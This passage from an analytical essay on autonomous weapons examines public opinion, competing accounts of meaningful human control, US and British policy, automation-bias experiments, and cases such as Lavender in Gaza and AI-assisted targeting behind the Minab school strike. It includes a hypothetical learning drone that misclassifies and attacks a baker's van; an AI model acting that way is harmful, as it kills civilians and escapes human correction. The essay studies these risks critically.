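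The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so they do not show that opinion softened between 2019 and 2026. The later survey described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met more resistance on principle. The later survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have seen more of these weapons than people in most other countries.

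Neither poll can show whether it is wrong for a machine to kill. Majorities have approved of terrible things in wartime, and few respondents are likely to have considered artillery, landmines or a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Polls are better suited to testing some opponents' factual claim that people everywhere recoil from the idea. In the 2026 survey, people in all nine countries liked autonomous killing less than any other use of military AI, but in eight of them the average respondent did not reject it. These results offer some support for a government that wants to ban such weapons in the name of the public conscience, though less than the 2019 poll suggested.

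## What human control over a lethal decision requires

A government that permits autonomous weapons still has to settle how much of each attack a person must decide, and how early. The argument's third step is that a person must make the ethical judgement while it can still determine what the weapon attacks. This requirement is usually called meaningful human control, and most of the disagreement is about how much understanding, time and power the person needs.

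Article 36, a British campaign group, put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute its success partly to "constructive ambiguity", since governments that disagree about a ban can all favour human control. The phrase also let diplomats stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the principle that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but did not agree on what makes control meaningful.

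### Two hours over a ten-kilometre square

Suppose an air force wants to open a path for bombers that will arrive at noon. At ten o'clock the commander launches a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one stays inside a square ten kilometres on each side and attacks the first radar whose signal matches one in its library of enemy radar signals. It has no data link, so nobody can call it back. The weapon resembles the Harpy, whose newer version can search for up to nine hours.

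Two versions of the case help distinguish the main accounts of control. In the desert version, the radars stand on concrete bases and nobody lives in the square. In the village version, the radars are on trucks, which their crews drive between three villages and sometimes park beside a clinic.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, require human control over each attack. They say the weapon must be predictable, reliable and transparent to its user. The user must have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, and must be able to judge and intervene in time. Someone must be accountable afterwards. In law, one attack can include several strikes on several objects, but Roff and Moyes oppose defining an attack so broadly that it includes a whole campaign, because one human decision could then cover every strike in it.

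In the desert, the commander meets these conditions fairly well, except that he cannot step in. He fails to meet them in the villages because his information goes out of date. Suppose a given radar has a 5 per cent chance of moving in any ten minutes. The chance that it has moved is about 10 per cent after twenty minutes and 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent, after two hours. By noon the commander has little idea what is standing next to the radar. To meet Roff and Moyes's conditions, he would need a shorter flight, a smaller area or a data link.

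In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control that do not depend on timing. The first, tracking, requires the behaviour of the whole system, planners and machine together, to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and knew that others could rightly hold them responsible for it. Having someone at the controls guarantees neither. An operator who presses a button whenever a light turns green adds nothing to tracking, because the light determines what happens.

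The desert attack can meet both conditions. The main reason to hold fire would be the presence of civilians, and the planners have responded by choosing an empty square. In the village version, tracing may still succeed if the commander fully understood what might happen. Tracking fails because a radar parked beside a clinic is a strong reason to wait, and the munition cannot respond to it. This defect is present even on days when no crew parks there.

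Ekelhof, whose account of NATO targeting supplied the phases of the railway strike, thinks debates about the weapon's last minutes overlook most of the control that armed forces exercise. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, using coordinates someone else worked out, cannot see the target and may know little about it. Few people would call that bomb uncontrolled, because other people vetted the target, estimated the damage and approved the strike. On this view, the desert attack easily meets the requirement for human control. The village attack may meet it too, if the staff knew that the radars moved, estimated the harm for the worst places where a crew might park and gave the commander a real choice. Ekelhof's account accurately describes how armies work, but it sets no clear threshold, because a staff can complete every phase of the targeting cycle and still send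 a munition that nobody should have sent.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard of human control for every weapon. A scale of control such as Noel Sharkey's helps explain their proposal. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a particular target before any attack. At the next level, a person chooses from a list of targets drawn up by software. Below that, the software chooses the target and a person must approve it, and at the level below, a person has only a limited time to veto the choice. At the lowest level, the software selects and attacks targets alone. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the higher levels by default, because nobody can predict well how autonomous weapons will behave in war. Under their proposal, states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, provided that people could still act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, bear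 responsibility for the result and make the moral decision themselves.

Interceptors such as Israel's Iron Dome, which attack incoming objects, would be natural exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry more about the Harpy, because it searches for a long time, is poor at telling things apart, and may encounter civilians who suddenly come into view. Both versions of the radar case would therefore fail until states agreed to an exception, which would be easier to negotiate for the desert version.

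A third version shows the disagreement more clearly. The munition is again over the villages, but it now has a camera and breaks off its dive if there is a person or an occupied building within 200 metres. In trials it has done so almost every time. It still has no data link, and no person picks the radar it attacks. The verdicts below are inferences from each account, since none of these writers discusses exactly this case.

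| Account | Desert | Villages | Villages, with the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over each attack (Roff and Moyes) | Mostly passes | Fails | Doubtful, because nobody can step in |
| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Passes | Fails on tracking | Passes if the camera detects what matters |
| Control across the targeting cycle (Ekelhof) | Passes | Depends on the planning | Depends on the planning and the trials |
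| Graded control (Amoroso and Tamburrini) | Fails without an agreed exception | Fails | Fails without an agreed exception |

The villagers would probably care most about tracking, because the camera protects them. But no one can list all the reasons a weapon ought to respond to. For example, a camera that detects people will not detect that a ceasefire began at eleven o'clock. The commander's reasons may also conflict with the villagers', and it is unclear whose count. Roff and Moyes's conditions are easier to inspect, because anyone can check whether a weapon has a time limit and a data link, but the link is useful only if the person at the other end uses it well.

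Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is the most cautious, and in the desert it seems too cautious. An operator watching the munition there would protect at most the radar's crew. If the other three accounts are right about the desert, the third step does not require a person to decide at the moment of the strike. The person who decides must be able to foresee nearly everything that could matter morally before the strike, or somebody or something must be able to catch what that person missed.

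### Deciding in advance

Some researchers want people to decide earlier. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the idea of control assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them. They think that as machines become more capable, people should command them instead of controlling them. Their model is mission command, which began in the Prussian army and which NATO has adopted as its overall philosophy. The commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation, the desired outcome and the risks they may take, and lets them choose the method.

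A lieutenant with orders of this kind would understand that the radar matters only because of the bombers. If the bombers turned back at half past eleven, he would see no point in destroying a radar beside a clinic. The munition would attack it anyway. Mission command relies on trust, shared understanding and initiative, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of its principles. That is a serious weakness in the proposal. A subordinate can fill the gaps in an order because he knows what it is for, and he can object to it. With a machine that can do neither, the commander must find the gaps himself, and his main task is to write good limits in advance.

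Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, proposed in 2023 that commanders should set out in advance the conditions in which a weapon may attack. She borrowed the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would refuse if they later became unable to speak. A commander could make the judgement with time to think and a lawyer present, even if the attack itself took a fraction of a second, and a document would show who made it. That judgement might well be better than one made by an operator eleven hours into a shift.

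The exceptions a commander writes into an advance directive are useful only if the weapon can detect when they apply. Critics object that a commander who signs an order at ten o'clock cannot know that a school bus will drive past the radar at twenty past eleven, or that an enemy soldier will come out with his hands up. But buses and surrenders are ordinary events in war, so he could write a rule for each without knowing when they will happen. A munition that senses only radar signals could not apply either rule.

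A defender can reply that the commander may weigh the risk of an undetected bus like any other risk. Suppose a bus carrying 20 children passes the radar every thirty minutes and is within range of the blast for one minute each time. If the munition dives at a random moment, the chance that the bus is within range is 1 in 30, so the expected number of children killed is at most 20 × 1/30, or about 0.67. A commander might accept that risk to destroy a radar that threatens a dozen aircrews. Older weapons carry similar risks. A cruise missile can fly for more than an hour after launch, and a bus may be passing when it arrives.

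The defender has shown that the expected harm might be proportionate, but the attack must also satisfy the duty of precautions. Someone watching through a camera would wait a minute for the bus to pass, with almost no military disadvantage. Under that duty, a commander who could have had a camera and a communications link needs a good reason for doing without them. Enemy jamming may be a good reason in some places, but convenience would not be.

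Surrender is harder to deal with in advance. No military advantage can justify attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, so a commander cannot treat the surrender as one more harm to weigh. This problem is severe for weapons that target soldiers, who can surrender between the order and the strike, and less serious for munitions that target equipment such as radars. Deciding in advance is therefore much easier to defend for weapons that attack objects.

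### The American rules

American policy allows people to make the lethal decision in advance. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Human Rights Watch considers a missed chance to clear up an ambiguity. Under that standard, people can exercise their judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to steer it or approve each strike.

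The directive also contains firmer requirements. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions. Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must review it and verify that its training and doctrine let people exercise judgement, and that arrangements exist to monitor changes in how and where forces use it. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the setting requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, though Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

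Under the directive, an order to attack any enemy radar in the square makes the munition autonomous, because a type of target is not a "specific target group". Since it is also an offensive weapon, it needs senior review. But the Department of Defense counts some munitions that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, if procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. If the commander selects the known radars in the desert and the munition switches on its seeker only when they are in range, the same weapon might not need senior review. That classification would be hard to defend over the villages, where the radars may move for two hours. The category therefore depends partly on how well the staff know the area, which is sensible but gives them an incentive to overstate what they know.

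According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the American military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Just Security has found no reports of one in use, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that there are none.

Written requirements do not guarantee that people will follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, published a survey of ten officials, each from a different Pentagon AI project. KJZZ reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The survey covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage or were not weapons. Still, these officials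 should have been able to describe the monitoring that the directive relies on.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update of the directive by 3 September. The Pentagon must review the directive every year after that. The new text must secure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". It must also fit the memorandum's policy that military AI be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action "as needed". A munition that nobody can recall would not meet a strict reading of that policy, though under a looser reading the time limit and the boundary of the square might be enough.

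No new directive seems to have become public by the time governments met in Geneva in November. The Pentagon may still have met its deadline by issuing the text without publicising it. It must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, so some legislators may know more than the public. Congress may also intervene. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* links the wider interest in the directive to the Pentagon's recent use of AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran.

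In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the official procedure by which American forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

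This is a forecast, and it does not authorise any weapon. The drafters also acknowledge that relying on AI alone creates "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires clear ethical guidelines, but they provide none. The chapter matters because it is part of targeting doctrine, which covers the whole cycle, including the earlier phases in which staff find and vet targets. Ekelhof locates most human control in those phases. If software began to initiate them while people monitored it, an army could keep a person at the trigger and still lose much of the control that her account depends on.

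A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may accurately describe what American forces do now, but it is stricter than the 2023 directive requires, and the Pentagon could abandon a statement to a journalist much more easily than a directive.

### Britain and Geneva

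British ministers have long promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons. That promise restricted little under the Ministry of Defence's old definition because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini note, no existing or foreseeable weapon meets it. A House of Lords committee called the definition "out of step" with international usage. The ministry's 2022 policy instead required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can be involved by supervising the weapon live or by setting its limits beforehand. In 2023 another Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to be more specific about human control.

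The 2022 wording of Britain's requirement for human involvement already allows a good deal of speed. A commander could arguably meet it by approving a target type, a map square and a two-hour limit, without an operator confirming the strike. The main argument for relaxing the requirement is that a force that waits for a person may lose to one that does not, so advocates need to explain which weapons the current wording prevents. The most likely answer is weapons for use in populated areas or against people, where deciding in advance is hardest to justify.

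The international talks use similar language. Hepworth and colleagues report that the Geneva expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines the American term "judgement", the critics' term "control" and the British emphasis on context. Most delegations can therefore reconcile it with their own policies, but it does not settle whether the radar munition may fly over the villages.

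Under the two-year mandate of November 2026, the group will also recommend the legal form of an instrument, which could be a binding protocol. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026, and the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all others. Such a treaty might still allow the radar munition in the desert, with limits on where and how long it could search.

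A large majority of states want to go further than the conference did. According to the Red Cross, 163 of them had backed a call for negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee. Austria has led that effort for years, with strong support from Latin America. Russia has long argued that existing law is enough, and the United States has generally preferred voluntary standards. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a binding text when the two years are up.

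## Whether human approval amounts to judgement in practice

The Pentagon and the Israeli military both say that people, not software, decide on their attacks. Critics generally accept that a person approves the targets, but many doubt that the approval involves much thought. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that human oversight in recent wars formally meets the demand for a human in the loop, but that incentives, political pressure and opaque software undermine this oversight. If they are right, armies can satisfy the argument's third step on paper but not in practice, because the person's judgement no longer determines what the weapon attacks.

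An approval is a judgement only if the person would have refused a bad target. Researchers can test this by giving people wrong advice and seeing whether they notice. Most of the evidence concerns decision-support systems, since nobody approves an autonomous weapon's individual attacks.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, and it can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it.

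*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. After AI advice, the chance of switching was about 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggested that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most. But Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so their figures don't measure how often the advice misled people.

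Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to unreliable advice. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 people). Their accuracy was 72.1 per cent in the first experiment and 65.0 per cent in the second before the robot spoke, and fell to 53.8 and 41.3 per cent when it disagreed.

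These reversals look alarming, especially as the robot had told participants it could be wrong. But participants had only a brief memory to check its opinion against, and their average confidence in that memory was about 55 per cent. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so random advice from a person might have done as much damage. Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble military procedure.

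In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who were closer to the job than the public sample tested earlier. They compared the cadets with 702 members of that sample who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could see the features that settled the answer and so could check the AI's advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because they also count trials in which the AI was right. Using only the trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

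Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. These figures are probably too high, because they treat anyone who kept their first answer after correct advice as having rejected the advice. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, close to the total number of easier trials in which they would have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524). It therefore seems to include cadets who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right.

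Training may explain why the cadets did better, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. The public had taken the test three years earlier, and people who get into West Point may differ from other students even before training. (Horowitz, who co-wrote both studies, is also the former official who presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive.) Less reassuringly, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although that description had no bearing on whether the advice was correct. An officer looking at a targeting screen usually has to rely on a similar assurance from someone else.

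For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system. The study included 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the collateral damage would be high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no automation bias.

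This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever the computer proposes, but it is weaker evidence that they judge well. Someone who refuses a strike because software proposed it has not weighed the harm to civilians any better than someone who approves it for that reason. More detail made participants as willing to act on the software's information as on an analyst's, which is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. One reader of Schneier on Security also wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

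*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing ethical judgement itself. For three months, 62 American cadets worked on simulated operations, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Saving every civilian would mean about six million deaths in total, and saving every soldier about four million. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer, with almost the same share in the robot group (48.8 per cent) as in the human group (47.6 per cent). The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

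Changing one's mind after hearing a good reason is part of judging well, and some cadets might have changed their answers without advice if the researchers had asked again. Still, cadets who changed their answers one way and then another in a single session seem to have been following whatever advice came last. The robot had no special influence over them, so replacing it with a human adviser would not have solved the problem.

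The rate at which people deferred to machines varied across these experiments. It was highest where participants could not check the advice, and much lower where they could see the evidence or had to approve a strike with serious consequences. None of the experiments involved reviewing hundreds of names in a shift, which critics say happened in Gaza.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a decision-support system. According to the officers, it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the early weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that a sample check had found errors in about 10 per cent of cases, and that the army went ahead anyway. A reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly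 to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Relying on a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues write that the claim about operators having only seconds to decide was probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had accepted.

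If the officers' figures are right, the arithmetic is simple:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours of review

The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and nobody outside the army knows how good the sample was, so the first result is not a death toll. The second result is the total time based on the officers' estimate. At that rate, one person working eight-hour shifts could have finished the whole list in 26 days.

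A reviewer who only confirms that the target is a man will catch Lavender's mistake when it marks a militant's wife because she uses his old phone, but not when it marks a policeman or a militant's cousin who has the same name. The rejection rate would be better evidence than the review time of whether reviewers exercised judgement. If about one name in ten was wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected about 3,700 names. If they rejected almost none, their approval added almost nothing.

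Even with a list that long, the reviewers could have taken more time. A hundred analysts spending ten minutes on each name would have finished in about eight shifts each. But ten minutes may not be enough to establish that someone is a combatant, and at three hours a name the same analysts would have needed about 139 shifts each. An army that wants reviews that thorough has to shorten the list or hire many more people.

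Even if Kahn and colleagues are right about the 20 seconds, the decision to accept a given level of confidence still matters. It resembles the certainty threshold in Arkin's ethical governor, which people set before the mission. A commander who accepts a one-in-ten error rate has made a grave ethical judgement about the list as a whole, without considering any of the 3,700 people individually. A reviewer who spends a few seconds on each name cannot correct that judgement.

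### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The American system is easier to describe because its makers and users talk about it. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. It then classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike packages. Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Receiving a finished justification saves an officer work, but also gives the officer less occasion to discover that the case is weak.

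Maven is a decision-support system, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, says that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. But Maven lets far fewer people do the work. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where about twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

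The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. An article in War on the Rocks divides the 86,400 seconds in a day by 1,000 and gets "roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision". That figure is the average time between strikes, not the time anyone spent deciding on one. If each decision took two hours, keeping up the pace would have required 7,200 ÷ 86.4, or about 83, decisions under way at once, which is a lot but not impossible for a force of that size. The Americans could also have vetted many targets weeks before the war, since sites such as air bases and missile depots would already have existed.

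The average is just as consistent with poor review. One officer might have glanced at a summary and approved fifty targets with a single signature. To judge how carefully targets were reviewed, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed them, when they started, how long each file was open and how many targets they rejected. The 20-second figure from Gaza is different because the officers there were describing how long a single review took.

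### The school in Minab

On that first day, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, but a UN fact-finding mission later put the number at 157. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that 123 children were killed, citing Bloomberg's report on an internal Pentagon investigation.

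The Minab school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that was part of the Guard's compound until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images later showed a playground and separate entrances. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, an American intelligence analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility seven years later.

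Officials familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets. They also mentioned cuts to the staff responsible for protecting civilians, and said some personnel had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials who spoke to the news site Semafor in March also blamed people for feeding Maven stale data.

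No published finding establishes that AI chose the school or caused the strike. American forces used Maven in the campaign, and anonymous officials say that some staff trusted it too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry. Nothing in the reporting suggests that an autonomous weapon was involved, and a Tomahawk of this kind flies to a target that people have assigned.

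If the officials' account is correct, the failure at Minab was an error of omission, in which people missed a problem because the software raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues could not measure that kind of error, because their participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The officer who approved the strike may have read the file carefully and still found nothing wrong with it. If so, an extra confirmation button would not have helped, because he would have sincerely approved the wrong building again. His judgement could have saved the school only if somebody had shown him the playground.

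Even when its data are current, software can limit what a commander sees. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends, from a "triage trap", in which the software has removed options before the commander knows there was a choice. An experiment that measures how people respond to advice will miss the triage trap, because participants respond only to what the screen shows.

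### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its operator near the end of the flight. Manufacturers have therefore added software that keeps following the object the operator has marked, so the drone can complete the attack without a signal.

Suppose an operator watches a truck through a drone's camera for three minutes, sees soldiers unloading shells, and marks it as the target. The link fails when the drone is 500 metres away and flying at 25 metres a second. For the last 20 seconds nobody can call off the strike, even if a child runs up to the truck. The operator has lost control, and the duty of precautions is relevant to that loss, but he still judged this truck on evidence he saw himself. The drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target.

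The drone's classification depends on what it does if its software loses the truck behind some trees. If it searches for another vehicle, it is selecting its own target, which the operator never approved, whereas a drone that flies on into an empty field has attacked only what a person chose. If Ukrainian specialists are right, the Russian drone at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station also selected its exact target itself.

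Ukrainian manufacturers also have a practical reason to leave target selection to people. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Military Times also reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, according to the Defense Department's own data. This reason will weaken as recognition improves, and it does not bear on whether machines should be allowed to make the judgement.

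The operator in this example comes closer to exercising judgement than the reviewers the Israeli officers described, even though his weapon finishes its attack on its own and Lavender cannot fire anything. The category of a system therefore does not determine how much a person decides.

### What could make approval count

The evidence shows that an approval on its own proves very little about whether the reviewer exercised judgement. An army can record a human decision for every strike even when the reviewer had no time, no way to check the file or no reason to suspect it. Reviewers do not always defer to the targeting system, and in the Israeli experiment they did the reverse. Defenders of decision-support systems can accept all this and still argue that armies should improve the conditions for judgement instead of giving up the software.

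The most popular remedy is a better interface, usually one that explains the machine's recommendation. In the Israeli experiment, this at least made people less wary of the software, but results from civilian research are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews several civilian studies. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task from scratch. Requiring people to commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's has reduced automation bias more reliably in one-off decisions, but three versions of this approach failed with 373 participants who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric patients. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested a decision aid in a simulated ship-collision task. Participants did better when the instructions explained which features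 of the situation the aid used, but displaying the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit.

These results support using simple aids that make mistakes easy to spot. A targeting file could show the last satellite image, its date and any conflicting record from another database. At Minab, that might have been enough to reveal the mistake. For the ethical part of the decision, Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time, so that an adviser's latest message does not decide the outcome.

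The military could also use AI to look for reasons against a strike. The War on the Rocks article with the 86-second calculation proposes software that argues against every targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Similar work has begun. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since Minab and uses AI more to verify intelligence, and Palantir has built tools to flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Such checks could save lives, but they also encourage staff to assume that software will notice old intelligence, an assumption that reportedly proved wrong at Minab. Someone still has to test how often the checking software misses a school and tell the reviewers the result.

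Slowing down would also help, because even a perfect interface is useless to someone with no time to read it. Commanders object that slowness gives the enemy time to hide or shoot first. This objection is serious when the target is a mobile missile launcher but weaker when it is a building that has stood in the same place for a decade, although surprise matters on the first day of a war. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse for failing to verify them.

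Cutting the number of targets per reviewer may be the most dependable remedy, because it requires no change in human psychology. Shereshevsky illustrates the pressure on reviewers by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or hit everything. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest restoring some of that restraint by allowing software-assisted strikes only on high-value targets, or by presuming such a strike illegal if expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number. A fixed number would be easier to enforce than a commander's judgement of what is proportionate, but the enemy might respond by moving its forces closer to civilians.

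An army could also keep the 50 targets and hire more reviewers. At three hours per target, the reviews would take 150 hours, which is a day's work for about 19 people on eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon can easily afford that many reviewers, but commanders would have to let them reject targets and accept a slower campaign when they did. Before Minab, the Pentagon had been cutting the staff who did this kind of work, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

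## Whether anyone is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

If the officials who described the Minab strike are right, several people made mistakes that led to it. An autonomous weapon could produce a harder case, in which everyone does their job competently and the weapon still attacks a school bus. According to the argument's fourth step, someone must be answerable for such a killing. Philosophers have written mostly about the moral form of the accountability gap, called the responsibility gap, in which blaming anyone would be unfair. A court might still convict someone or make a state pay, but that would not show that anyone deserved the blame.

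### Machines that learn

Matthias described the problem for machines in general in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People usually hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this is no longer fair once a machine can learn, because neither of them can predict its behaviour, even in principle. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

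Suppose a drone's software keeps learning from the footage of its own attacks. After two months it treats any van with a roof rack as a mortar carrier, because most of the vans in its footage carried mortars, and it attacks a baker's van. On Matthias's account, neither the programmers nor the operator is to blame, because the programmers never wrote a rule about roof racks and the operator had no way of finding one inside a neural network.

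That conclusion depends on what the drone's makers needed to predict. Nobody could have known that the drone would attack this van, but its makers could easily have known that software that learns unsupervised will sometimes learn something false. They could have switched the learning off before arming the drone, and they are to blame if they had no good reason to leave it on.

### Sparrow's argument

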